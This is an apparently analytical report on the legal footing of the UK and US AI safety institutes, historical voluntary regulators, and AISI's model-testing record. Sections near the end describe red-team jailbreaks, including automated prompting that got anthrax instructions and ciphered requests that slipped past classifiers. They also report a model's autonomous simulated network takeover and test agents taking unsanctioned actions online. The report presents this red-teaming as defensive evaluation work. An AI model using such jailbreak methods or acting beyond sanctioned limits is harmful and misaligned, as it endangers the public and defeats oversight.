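The leading English case on public bodies without a statute concerned the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, which supervised company takeovers in the City of London. In 1986 Datafin and Norton Opax were both bidding for McCorquodale, a printing firm. Datafin complained that Norton Opax had secretly acted together with another investor, contrary to the Panel's code. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin asked the courts to review that decision.

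In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel's decisions even though the Panel had no powers under statute, prerogative or contract. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, remarked that the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support". The court reasoned that the government had chosen to leave takeovers to the Panel instead of legislating, that other authorities punished firms that broke its code, and that companies in the market could not realistically opt out.

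Under *Datafin*, the courts consider what a body does as well as where its power comes from. They may be able to review a body if it performs a public function or its decisions have consequences in public law, but not if its power comes solely from the consent of the people it deals with. The company Datafin lost because the court found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. The judges also said they would usually give guidance for future cases rather than disrupt a live takeover.

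While AISI remains part of a department, its decisions are legally those of a minister. The courts already review ministers' non-statutory decisions, as in *ex parte C* and *Shrewsbury*, so AISI's critics do not need *Datafin*. It would matter if the government turned AISI into a separate company or handed its testing to private evaluators.

In that case, the test would plausibly cover some of the work. A body the government set up to warn the public about dangerous models would be performing a public function. If it downloaded an open-weight model without asking and published a damaging report on it, the developer could say it had never consented to anything. A challenge to private testing under a voluntary agreement would be harder to bring. In December 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review a decision by the Jockey Club, which then ran British horse racing, because the club's power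 over the racehorse owner in the case came from an agreement between them.

A developer might win a case against AISI if the institute published serious criticism without giving the developer a fair chance to respond. It would be much less likely to win by arguing that the testers had chosen the wrong method, because judges generally defer to experts on technical questions. Members of the public who thought AISI should have tested a particular model would have an even weaker case. Courts can make a public body carry out a statutory duty, but no statute gives AISI a duty to test anything.

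### The American institute's legal basis

CAISI also lacks its own statute. A 2026 draft bill would give it one, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has had a statute since 1901, when Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST's general functions include developing measurements and test methods, helping industry with voluntary standards and making contracts for joint research. Evaluating an AI model is a kind of measurement, so CAISI's work falls within those functions.

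Congress also gave NIST explicit work on AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act directs NIST to support best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing its risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023. The American institute has a clearer legislative basis than the British one because Congress had asked its parent agency to work on AI before the institute existed. But the act governs NIST's work, not developers' conduct, and its repeated use of the word "voluntary" means it is hard to read as giving NIST power to compel developers.

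A president can use an executive order to tell an agency how to use its existing powers, but not to create new powers over private companies. The Supreme Court established this limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST a long list of AI tasks, and the Commerce Department set up the institute to carry out many of them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute survived because NIST still had its statutes and its money. According to FedScoop, a 2026 order included a request for early access to AI models.

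NIST can work with companies through a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that Congress authorised for federal laboratories in 1986. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and expertise but may not pay the company. The company may contribute money, staff, equipment or intellectual property, and an AI developer's contribution could include access to an unreleased model. The law protects the company's trade secrets from disclosure and lets the parties keep some results confidential for up to five years.

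These terms suit model testing because a developer would be unlikely to share an unreleased product if competitors could get the details through a public records request. NIST used such agreements to enrol members of the consortium it formed around the institute. The institute announced its first arrangements for model access, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and called them memoranda of understanding. Under either name, a company has no obligations to the government until it agrees to them, and it can refuse to renew.

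Congress controls the institute mainly through money. The US Constitution forbids the government from spending without an appropriation, and an agency may use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress specifies. Congress can therefore close CAISI by refusing to fund it, or forbid a particular activity with a sentence in a spending bill. The draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its 2026 appropriation, but an authorisation does not provide the money, which Congress would still have to appropriate.

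The US House of Representatives has a counterpart to Britain's 1932 agreement, a rule against funding programmes that no statute authorises. The House often waives it, and the rule does not make the resulting spending unlawful.

American courts are less likely than British ones to review an institute's reports. Federal law generally lets them review only "final" agency action, which must have legal consequences. In 2002 a federal appeals court dismissed the tobacco industry's challenge to a report by the Environmental Protection Agency that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. The report had harmed the industry commercially, but it did not legally require anyone to do anything. CAISI could use the same defence if a developer sued over a critical evaluation.

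### Powers that need a statute

On these foundations, neither institute can demand a model or documents, delay a release, or impose a fine. In Britain the rule against seizing private papers without legal authority goes back to *Entick v Carrington* (1765), in which a court ruled against royal messengers who had searched a writer's house on a minister's warrant. Ministers also cannot create an offence and fine people for committing it, because the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) settled that the Crown cannot make new offences on its own authority. The common law lets ministers do many of the things that a private person can do, but these do not include ordering a company to hand over its software.

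An institute can attach conditions to something a company wants. The 1965 act expressly lets the Secretary of State require the recipient of a research grant to provide information. This is useful for supervising university researchers, but the leading AI companies do not need the money. Computer Weekly reported that £27 million was available for about 60 alignment projects, an average of £450,000 each, and that the government was counting on support from OpenAI and Microsoft. A government could get more leverage by refusing to buy AI systems that its institute had not tested, but developers could still sell those systems to everyone else.

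### General laws that reach AI developers

Some other authorities can compel AI developers to do things under laws that legislators wrote for different purposes. The table shows the main examples.

| Law | Demand information | Stop a product or transfer | Penalise a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes | Yes, for transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | Yes |
| US Defense Production Act | Yes, for national defence | No general power over releases | Yes, for refusing to comply |
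| UK data protection law | Yes | Yes, if it uses personal data unlawfully | Yes |
| UK product safety law | Yes | Yes, for unsafe consumer products | Yes |

Export controls can be the quickest legal tool to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, can require a licence before a company sends sensitive software or technical information abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The US government used export controls on AI again in June 2026.

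These controls target foreign access, so they do little about a model that endangers people in its developer's own country. They also generally exempt software that a company has already published, which excludes most open-weight models. Traditionally, letting a foreign customer use software over the internet has not counted as exporting it. Britain has similar controls under the Export Control Act 2002, with similar gaps.

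The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the American president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report on their largest training runs, model security and safety test results. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than developers were thought to have used for any model then. This came close to the compulsory access to information that the institute lacked, but it lasted only as long as the order, and companies had to report their results without having to pass any test. The act also lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other orders, and lawyers could argue over whether that extends to demanding a model for testing. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

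Data protection authorities can already act against AI products. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it made changes. Britain's Information Commissioner has comparable powers under closely related law, and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But these laws only cover personal data, and a model could help somebody design a weapon without misusing any. The United States has no general federal data protection law, though its Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims about a product's safety.

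British authorities can order a business to withdraw or recall an unsafe consumer product, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. Both systems developed around physical goods, so software sold on its own fits them poorly. Medical device law covers some software, and regulators can require evidence of safety before that software goes on sale. But the requirement depends on whether the developer intends a medical use, so a general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside it even if millions of people ask it about their health.

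An institute could give these authorities technical evidence that they lack the staff to produce. CAISI is well placed to do this because it belongs to the same department as the export control bureau. But if developers expected test results to lead to a licence requirement or a fine, they would have a reason to stop sharing models voluntarily.

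## Earlier technologies: bodies that acted before their statutes

Technical bodies oversaw risky technologies without legal powers before AI safety institutes existed. For nearly eight years from 1964, British drug companies sent their new medicines to a committee that had no legal power to stop their sale. British fertility clinics later applied for licences that had no legal force, and American biologists followed federal rules on genetic engineering that Congress never turned into a general law. The US Bureau of Mines had less success. Its engineers worked out how to prevent coal dust explosions, but for decades they could only advise mine owners to use their methods.

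### Drug safety in Britain after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, and by 1962 the British public knew that it caused severe birth defects. Until then, British companies had sold most new drugs entirely on their own responsibility, according to Wilson's 1966 magazine column *Living with Drugs*. A government sub-committee recommended that independent experts review new drugs with the industry's agreement. Two of its members dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. The government was already reviewing the law but expected legislation to take time, so it decided that action on drug safety "should not wait upon this legislation", according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1963).

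The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work in January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician. Companies submitted evidence before trying a drug on patients and again before selling it. The committee reviewed the companies' data and did no testing of its own. By the end of 1965 it had only six doctors, three pharmacists and a modest administrative staff (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, 2018). The staff settled many questions by telephone, and The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) put the average time for a marketing decision at under three months.

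Wilson thought companies cooperated because they knew the alternative was legislation, "the last thing they want". They also risked bad publicity, because the committee kept its decisions confidential unless a company sold a drug without its approval. Kenneth Robinson, the health minister, called the possibility of a public statement "a very powerful sanction" (Hansard, 1965). By then the committee had rejected ten drugs and had no evidence that anyone had sold them.

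But Robinson was reluctant to use this sanction. In July 1965 he told Parliament that five manufacturers had each apparently put a drug on sale without clearance. Hansard (1965) also records that he blamed misunderstandings and would not name the companies. The committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were off the market.

The committee received 791 submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970, according to Hansard (1972). In 1969 and 1970, about nine in ten were reformulations or mixtures of established drugs. Hansard's *Drugs committee on safety* reports that of 768 such submissions in 1969, the committee approved 633 and rejected 31. Companies withdrew another 29, and 75 stalled, generally because the evidence was inadequate. The committee formally rejected only 4%, although almost 18% failed to get approval. Wilson had already written in 1966 that companies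 usually withdrew a weak application before the committee could turn it down.

Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, but the new licensing system took effect only in September 1971, seven years and eight months after the committee started work. When Robinson introduced the bill, he said that without the committee's experience it "would have been a less good Bill", according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*. Robinson had reason to praise his own bill, but The Spectator recalled that he had attacked the voluntary scheme when the government first proposed it, saying that it would not work. The committee reported in 1965 that its lack of legal powers had not hampered it, but it still wanted Parliament to make the arrangements permanent.

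Parliament kept the two-stage review, the reliance on company data and the expert advisers. Dunlop became chairman of the new Medicines Commission. Approval was now compulsory, and *Orphans in the Market* notes that reviewers had to consider both whether a drug was safe and whether it worked. Companies gained formal rights to argue against a refusal. The new system also delayed clinical trials. Hartley and Maynard (1982), who surveyed the industry in 1980, even discussed a return to voluntary approval. By the time their study appeared, the government had shortened the delays by exempting suitable trials from the certificate the act required.

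The committee was weakest on drugs suspected of causing birth defects, the problem that had led to its creation. In 1967 Isabel Gal, a paediatrician, suggested that hormone pills sold as pregnancy tests might cause spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine. Primodos, the best-known of these pills, stayed on the British market until 1978, although women could take a harmless urine test instead. Olszynko-Gryn and colleagues call this a regulatory failure. In 2017 an official expert group concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link between the pills and birth defects. The historians' criticism therefore concerns the decision to leave an unnecessary drug on sale while its safety was in doubt.

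The committee did not review Primodos because the drug was already on sale in 1964. It asked doctors to report suspected side effects of any drug, but they reported perhaps 10% of the serious reactions they saw and an even smaller share of birth defects. Owen Wade, a senior member of the committee, later argued that publicity would have encouraged more doctors to report. The committee had preferred to persuade companies quietly. At first, the Medicines Act also required reviews only of new drugs. A review of older ones started in 1975 and took 15 years.

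### Embryo research before the 1990 act

Britain's next example came from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and in 1984 a government inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory body to license both fertility treatment and embryo research. It also recommended that research on an embryo stop 14 days after fertilisation. The pressure to regulate came from moral objections to experiments on embryos and a fear that science was moving too fast, rather than from deaths or injuries on the scale of thalidomide.

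The Medical Research Council, which distributes public research money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists acted before Parliament did. In March 1985 they founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority as an interim measure, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. Clinics and researchers applied for licences, and members of the authority normally visited them before it decided whether to grant one. The authority cost £82,000 in its first financial year (Hansard, 1986).

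Researchers had a strong reason to accept this supervision. In February 1985 MPs had voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have made embryo research a crime. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here* describes how opponents made long speeches until the bill ran out of time. With a ban so close, researchers needed to convince MPs that they could follow rules. Many also hoped for a law that would protect their work, whereas the drug companies had accepted voluntary review to put off a law. The research council paid for some embryo research, and the college's opinion mattered to a doctor's career.

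The authority had less influence over a clinic that disagreed with it. Its guidelines told doctors to transfer no more than three embryos to a woman, or four in exceptional cases, to limit dangerous multiple pregnancies. Ian Craft, who ran a large private IVF programme in London, publicly opposed the limit. The authority could withdraw its approval from a clinic but could not close it. The treatment continued to spread, and by January 1988 well over 1,000 children had been born through IVF performed by British doctors (Hansard, 1988).

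The government was slow to create a permanent replacement. It consulted the public in December 1986 and published its plans in November 1987. Veitch reported in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that ministers offered MPs a choice between licensing research under strict limits and in effect banning it. The Voluntary Licensing Authority became the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988, and in October 1989 ministers were still promising to legislate "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989). Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over as regulator in August 1991, almost six and a half years after the voluntary body began.

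In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research, reversing the result of five years earlier. The voluntary authority may have helped by giving them a working example of regulation. But Peter Braude, an embryo researcher who organised briefings for MPs, gives much of the credit to a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London. While Parliament was debating the bill, the team announced successful pregnancies from embryos it had tested for genetic disease, which gave MPs a medical benefit to weigh against their objections.

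Parliament kept licensing, inspection and the 14-day limit, and added criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison, but it did not anticipate everything a regulator would need. The HFEA complains in *House of Lords debate adequacy of the law* (2026) that it still cannot fine a clinic, so it may have to suspend or remove a licence when a smaller penalty would be fairer to patients.

### American rules for genetic engineering

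In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to form an expert committee. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

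The committee's advice led to guidelines in June 1976, less than two years later. NIH assigned experiments to four levels of laboratory containment according to their likely danger and prohibited a few outright. Institutions that took NIH money for this research had to follow the guidelines and form local committees to check that scientists did so. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried genetic treatments on patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval, and NIH responded by withdrawing some of his funding.

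Private companies did not need NIH grants, so they did not have to follow the guidelines. From 1980 NIH let them submit their plans voluntarily and promised to protect their trade secrets. Eli Lilly, for example, sought the committee's approval to produce insulin on an industrial scale with modified bacteria. Some cities imposed legal requirements of their own. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, legally required everyone doing such research in the city to follow the guidelines.

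Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the weakened bacteria used in most laboratories were unlikely to survive outside the lab. NIH relaxed its guidelines several times over the next few years. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate biotechnology products under existing laws on drugs, food, pesticides and other goods, which removed most of the remaining demand for a general statute.

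The NIH guidelines are the best historical argument for starting without a law. A statute passed in 1977 might have locked in strict containment rules just before most experts stopped supporting them. NIH could revise its guidelines much more easily and so correct its early mistakes. But the risk happened to look smaller as scientists learned more. If it had looked larger, NIH would still have had no authority over private companies.

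Even where NIH had leverage over researchers, it sometimes failed to get the information it asked for. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, died after doctors gave him a modified virus. NIH then looked at other trials using the same type of virus and found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, although the guidelines required them to. In 2019 NIH renamed the committee, ended its role in gene therapy and gave it a broader advisory job.

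### American mines and inspectors without powers

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, three years after the deadliest year in American coal mining. More than 3,200 coal miners died in 1907, including about 360 in a single explosion at Monongah, West Virginia. Unlike the other bodies, the bureau had a statute from the start, but that statute expressly denied its staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines. It is therefore a useful test of what technical knowledge can achieve without such authority.

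The bureau was good at research. Many mine owners doubted that coal dust could explode unless gas was also present, so in 1911 engineers set off a dust explosion before an invited crowd at an experimental mine near Pittsburgh. They also found a cheap way to stop coal dust from burning, called rock dusting, which meant spreading powdered limestone through the tunnels. The bureau tested explosives and electrical equipment too, and published lists of those safe enough for gassy mines. Manufacturers cooperated because being listed helped them sell their products.

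Mine owners had much less reason to cooperate. There were thousands of them, and anyone who paid for rock dusting had to compete with owners who did not. The states handled most regulation. Some adopted the bureau's findings, and Utah required rock dusting after an explosion killed 172 people at Castle Gate in 1924. Elsewhere, an owner could ignore federal advice without much fear that Congress would make it compulsory.

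Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941, after three explosions killed more than 200 miners in 1940. They could publish what they found but could not order anyone to fix it. In the following years, inspectors repeatedly reported dangerous amounts of dust at a mine in Centralia, Illinois, but the owners left much of it in place. In March 1947, an explosion there killed 111 people.

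Congress gave inspectors their first lasting enforcement powers in 1952, after 119 miners died at West Frankfort, Illinois. Inspectors could now order workers out of a mine in immediate danger, although mines with fewer than 15 underground workers were exempt. Congress did not add regular penalties for breaking the rules until 1969, a year after an explosion killed 78 at Farmington, West Virginia. Many of those rules, including requirements for rock dusting and approved equipment, came from the bureau's research. The bureau lost its enforcement work in 1973, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry it was also supposed to help.

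The bureau probably saved lives before 1941, but the statistics do not show how many. Coal mining deaths fell from 2,821 in 1910 to 1,266 in 1941. The number of miners fell by about a quarter over the same period, so the death rate dropped by roughly 40%. State laws and changes in mining methods must account for some of that decline.

### How the four bodies compare

| | Committee on Safety of Drugs | Voluntary Licensing Authority | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Bureau of Mines |
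|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1964 | 1985 | 1974 | 1910 |
| Prompt | Thalidomide | Moral controversy over IVF | Scientists' own warnings | Mine explosions |
| Reason to comply | Threat of legislation, bad publicity | Threat of a ban, research funding | Federal grants | Little for mine owners |
| Work done | 848 submissions in 1969 | Licences and site visits for clinics and researchers | Rules with four containment levels | Research, product tests, rescue training |
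| Wait for legal powers | 7 years 8 months | 6 years 5 months | No general statute | 31 years for entry, 42 for lasting enforcement powers |
| What lawmakers kept | Two-stage review, expert advisers | Licensing, inspection, 14-day limit | Local rules based on the guidelines | Safety standards from its research |
| Main failure | Older drugs and birth defects | Could not close a clinic | No authority over private companies | Owners ignored known dangers |

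The number of participants in a voluntary scheme mattered less than whether something could influence all of them. NIH reached hundreds of laboratories because they depended on the same funder. The British drug industry was large enough to produce about 800 submissions a year, but it had collectively promised to cooperate before the committee existed. The many mine owners had no common source of money or approval that the bureau could use to influence them.

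The embryo researchers and the biologists accepted supervision without a recent disaster, while American mine owners resisted it even after repeated explosions. Disasters had more effect on Congress, which passed mining laws within about a year of the explosions of 1940, 1951 and 1968, but each time gave inspectors only part of the power they would later need.

The likelihood of a statute mattered more. The drug companies and the embryo researchers both expected Parliament to act, and both had reason to show that they could behave well in the meantime. In American biology, grants took the place of that expectation, and researchers kept following the guidelines after the bills in Congress had failed. The Bureau of Mines had neither a credible threat of legislation nor money that mine owners needed. The four cases are consistent with the rule that a voluntary body needs either a credible prospect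 of legislation or some other way to penalize refusal.

A voluntary body's success can weaken the case for legislation, even when the threat of legislation produced that success. In 1970 The Spectator asked why Britain should replace a drug committee that was already quick, cheap and effective. The same article said that companies obeyed the committee because defiance would have forced the government to legislate. If ministers had taken the magazine's advice and abandoned the Medicines Act for good, companies would have had less to fear from defying the committee.

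### What carries over to AI

Four cases are too few to establish how often voluntary bodies work. They are also well known and left good records, while a voluntary scheme that collapsed after a year would be harder to find. The evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the outcome, such as ministers defending a policy and researchers who wanted to continue their work. It is impossible to know whether an immediate Medicines Act in the 1960s would have reduced harm to patients. High compliance does not prove that a scheme is safe, because companies can follow every recommendation of a committee that is not looking at the right drugs, as Primodos illustrates.

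The historical bodies also gave clearer answers than a safety institute does. The drug committee told a company whether it could reasonably sell a particular product, so everybody knew what defying it meant. AISI gives no such verdicts, so it is hard to punish a company for defying it, even through publicity.

The most important difference is where the companies are. The British fertility clinics, American laboratories and American mines were all in the country that supervised them, whereas AISI mostly tests models from foreign developers. Being foreign does not by itself rule out cooperation, since the West German maker of Primodos still had to deal with British officials. But a foreign drug company that lost access to Britain also lost the National Health Service as a customer, and its product could no longer harm British patients.

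The threat of a British statute is weaker for an AI developer in California than it was for drug companies in 1964, even if Parliament is equally determined to pass one. Parliament could restrict sales in Britain, but the developer could accept losing that market and carry on elsewhere. Someone abroad could still use the model to attack a British target. If the developer had released the weights, people in Britain could keep running copies that no company could recall.

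The American centre is in a stronger position. Most of the leading developers have staff, offices and computing equipment in the United States, so a threat of federal legislation could influence them much as it influenced British drug companies.

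## The UK institute's testing record without statutory powers

Although AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate, American companies have let it test many of their models before release, sometimes without the safeguards that ordinary users face. This cooperation took about a year to become regular. It faltered in September 2026, partly because the White House intervened, and British ministers had to negotiate to restore it.

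### From promises to published tests

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley summit that November, more companies endorsed government testing. Neither promise was a contract, and the companies didn't commit to giving access a fixed time before release or to taking any particular action if a test went badly.

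By February 2024, according to the Financial Times, developers were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and how it would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models without the institute testing them first. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had allowed something close to pre-deployment access. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for governments to monitor AI, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

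Politico relied heavily on unnamed sources, but the reluctance it described was understandable. Company insiders feared that if they gave Britain special access, other governments would ask for the same. A developer might then have to satisfy a dozen testing bodies before each release.

Access improved over the rest of 2024. In May the institute published results for five models that were already public, without naming them. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June. In November the British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an upgraded version of that model. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. Anthropic had released the upgrade four weeks earlier, so the public saw the results only after the model was in use. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed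 in December.

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, reports that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. By the end of 2025, the institute's own count had passed 30. These totals don't measure how often developers consented, because they include models that AISI tested after release. They also give little indication of how thorough each test was, because a quick run of automated questions and a study with human volunteers can each count as an evaluation.

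Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that officials thought developers had come forward because the institute was "world leading". A company that cooperates gets free help from specialists it might otherwise struggle to hire. The officials also said they wanted to work with more companies and that legislation would make this easier. Their comments suggest that voluntary testing worked best with a few large developers that already had safety teams and good relations with the government.

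### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that people could use the model to find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. AISI published its test results six days after the announcement.

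The AI Security Institute began its tests of Claude Mythos Preview with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

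Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But a single success was enough to show that the model could complete the whole attack, which no earlier model had done.

The simulation was also easier than many real targets. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. No defenders responded, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the office part of the network and was never properly tested on the industrial part.

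In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed that simulation before.

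In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling every eight months. It shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the newest models then exceeded that trend too, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The government used the April results quickly. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that two days after AISI published them, ministers sent business leaders an open letter about the increased risk of cyberattacks and what to do about it. AISI advised getting the basics right, such as installing security updates, restricting who can access a system and keeping good logs. Security experts also cited the results widely. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as remarkable, so an assessment from a body with nothing to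 sell was useful.

Farrell attributes AISI's speed partly to its unusual administrative arrangements. The institute could offer technical experts about twice normal civil service pay by classing the cost as research spending, and it had permission to recruit faster than most of government. None of this required a statute. Farrell thinks the British response lacked enforcement power, since AISI could warn companies about Mythos but had no say in who received it.

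### What developers do with the findings

AISI's work on safeguards gives developers more specific findings to act on. Its red team looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests.

The team has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. In one session, four testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that developers try to fix the problems and then report back.

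Two developers have publicly described fixes they made after government testing. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by retraining its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic said the same month that British and American government testers had got harmful requests past its classifiers, for example by writing them in cipher. After they found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system instead of just blocking that attack.

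OpenAI also says it tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. If it does this consistently, one report from an outside tester could improve several generations of models.

AI safeguards have become harder to break. The time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that protection still varied widely between companies. A determined group could easily spend a few hours on a jailbreak, though that much expert work may deter a casual user.

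The evidence that AISI caused the improvement is weaker than the evidence that the improvement happened. Developers run their own red teams, pay outside firms to find flaws and hear from independent researchers, and these groups may have found some of the same flaws as AISI. But Anthropic had little reason to credit government testers with a redesign if its own staff had prompted it.

A developer that ignored a report from AISI would face no penalty. The institute could publish the flaw, but this might help attackers before anyone had fixed it and would make other companies more wary of sharing their models. AISI also receives no information about how developers train their models, so it can often show that a safeguard fails but not why.

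Testing can also create risks. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that agents in AISI's July 2026 tests took unsanctioned actions online.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations. It did not let AISI test the model first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. British officials worried that the decision was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

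By 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, had asked Andy Burnham about Anthropic's refusal at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. Anthropic's refusal was therefore not part of a general boycott at that point. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) treated the refusal as an issue of transparency in the industry.

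In a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller account. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also said AISI spoke to Anthropic and other developers every day and had long-standing arrangements to test their models.

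After the letter, the refusal looked less like a quarrel with AISI in particular, but the reason was still unclear. Anthropic might have chosen to keep the model within the United States for security or commercial reasons, or it might have been responding to the US government, which had temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of the company's models in June.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI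 Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said the White House had asked for American review to come first, which would not be a permanent ban.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. In public, the government played down the request and said the two countries were working closely together. The American official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model is hard to check. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if American authorities had already reviewed the model or were willing to make an exception.

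The request came at an awkward time for Burnham, who was in New York that week for the United Nations General Assembly, proposing that AISI take a leading part in international work on AI safety. AISI would have had much less to offer other countries if it could not see the latest American models before release.

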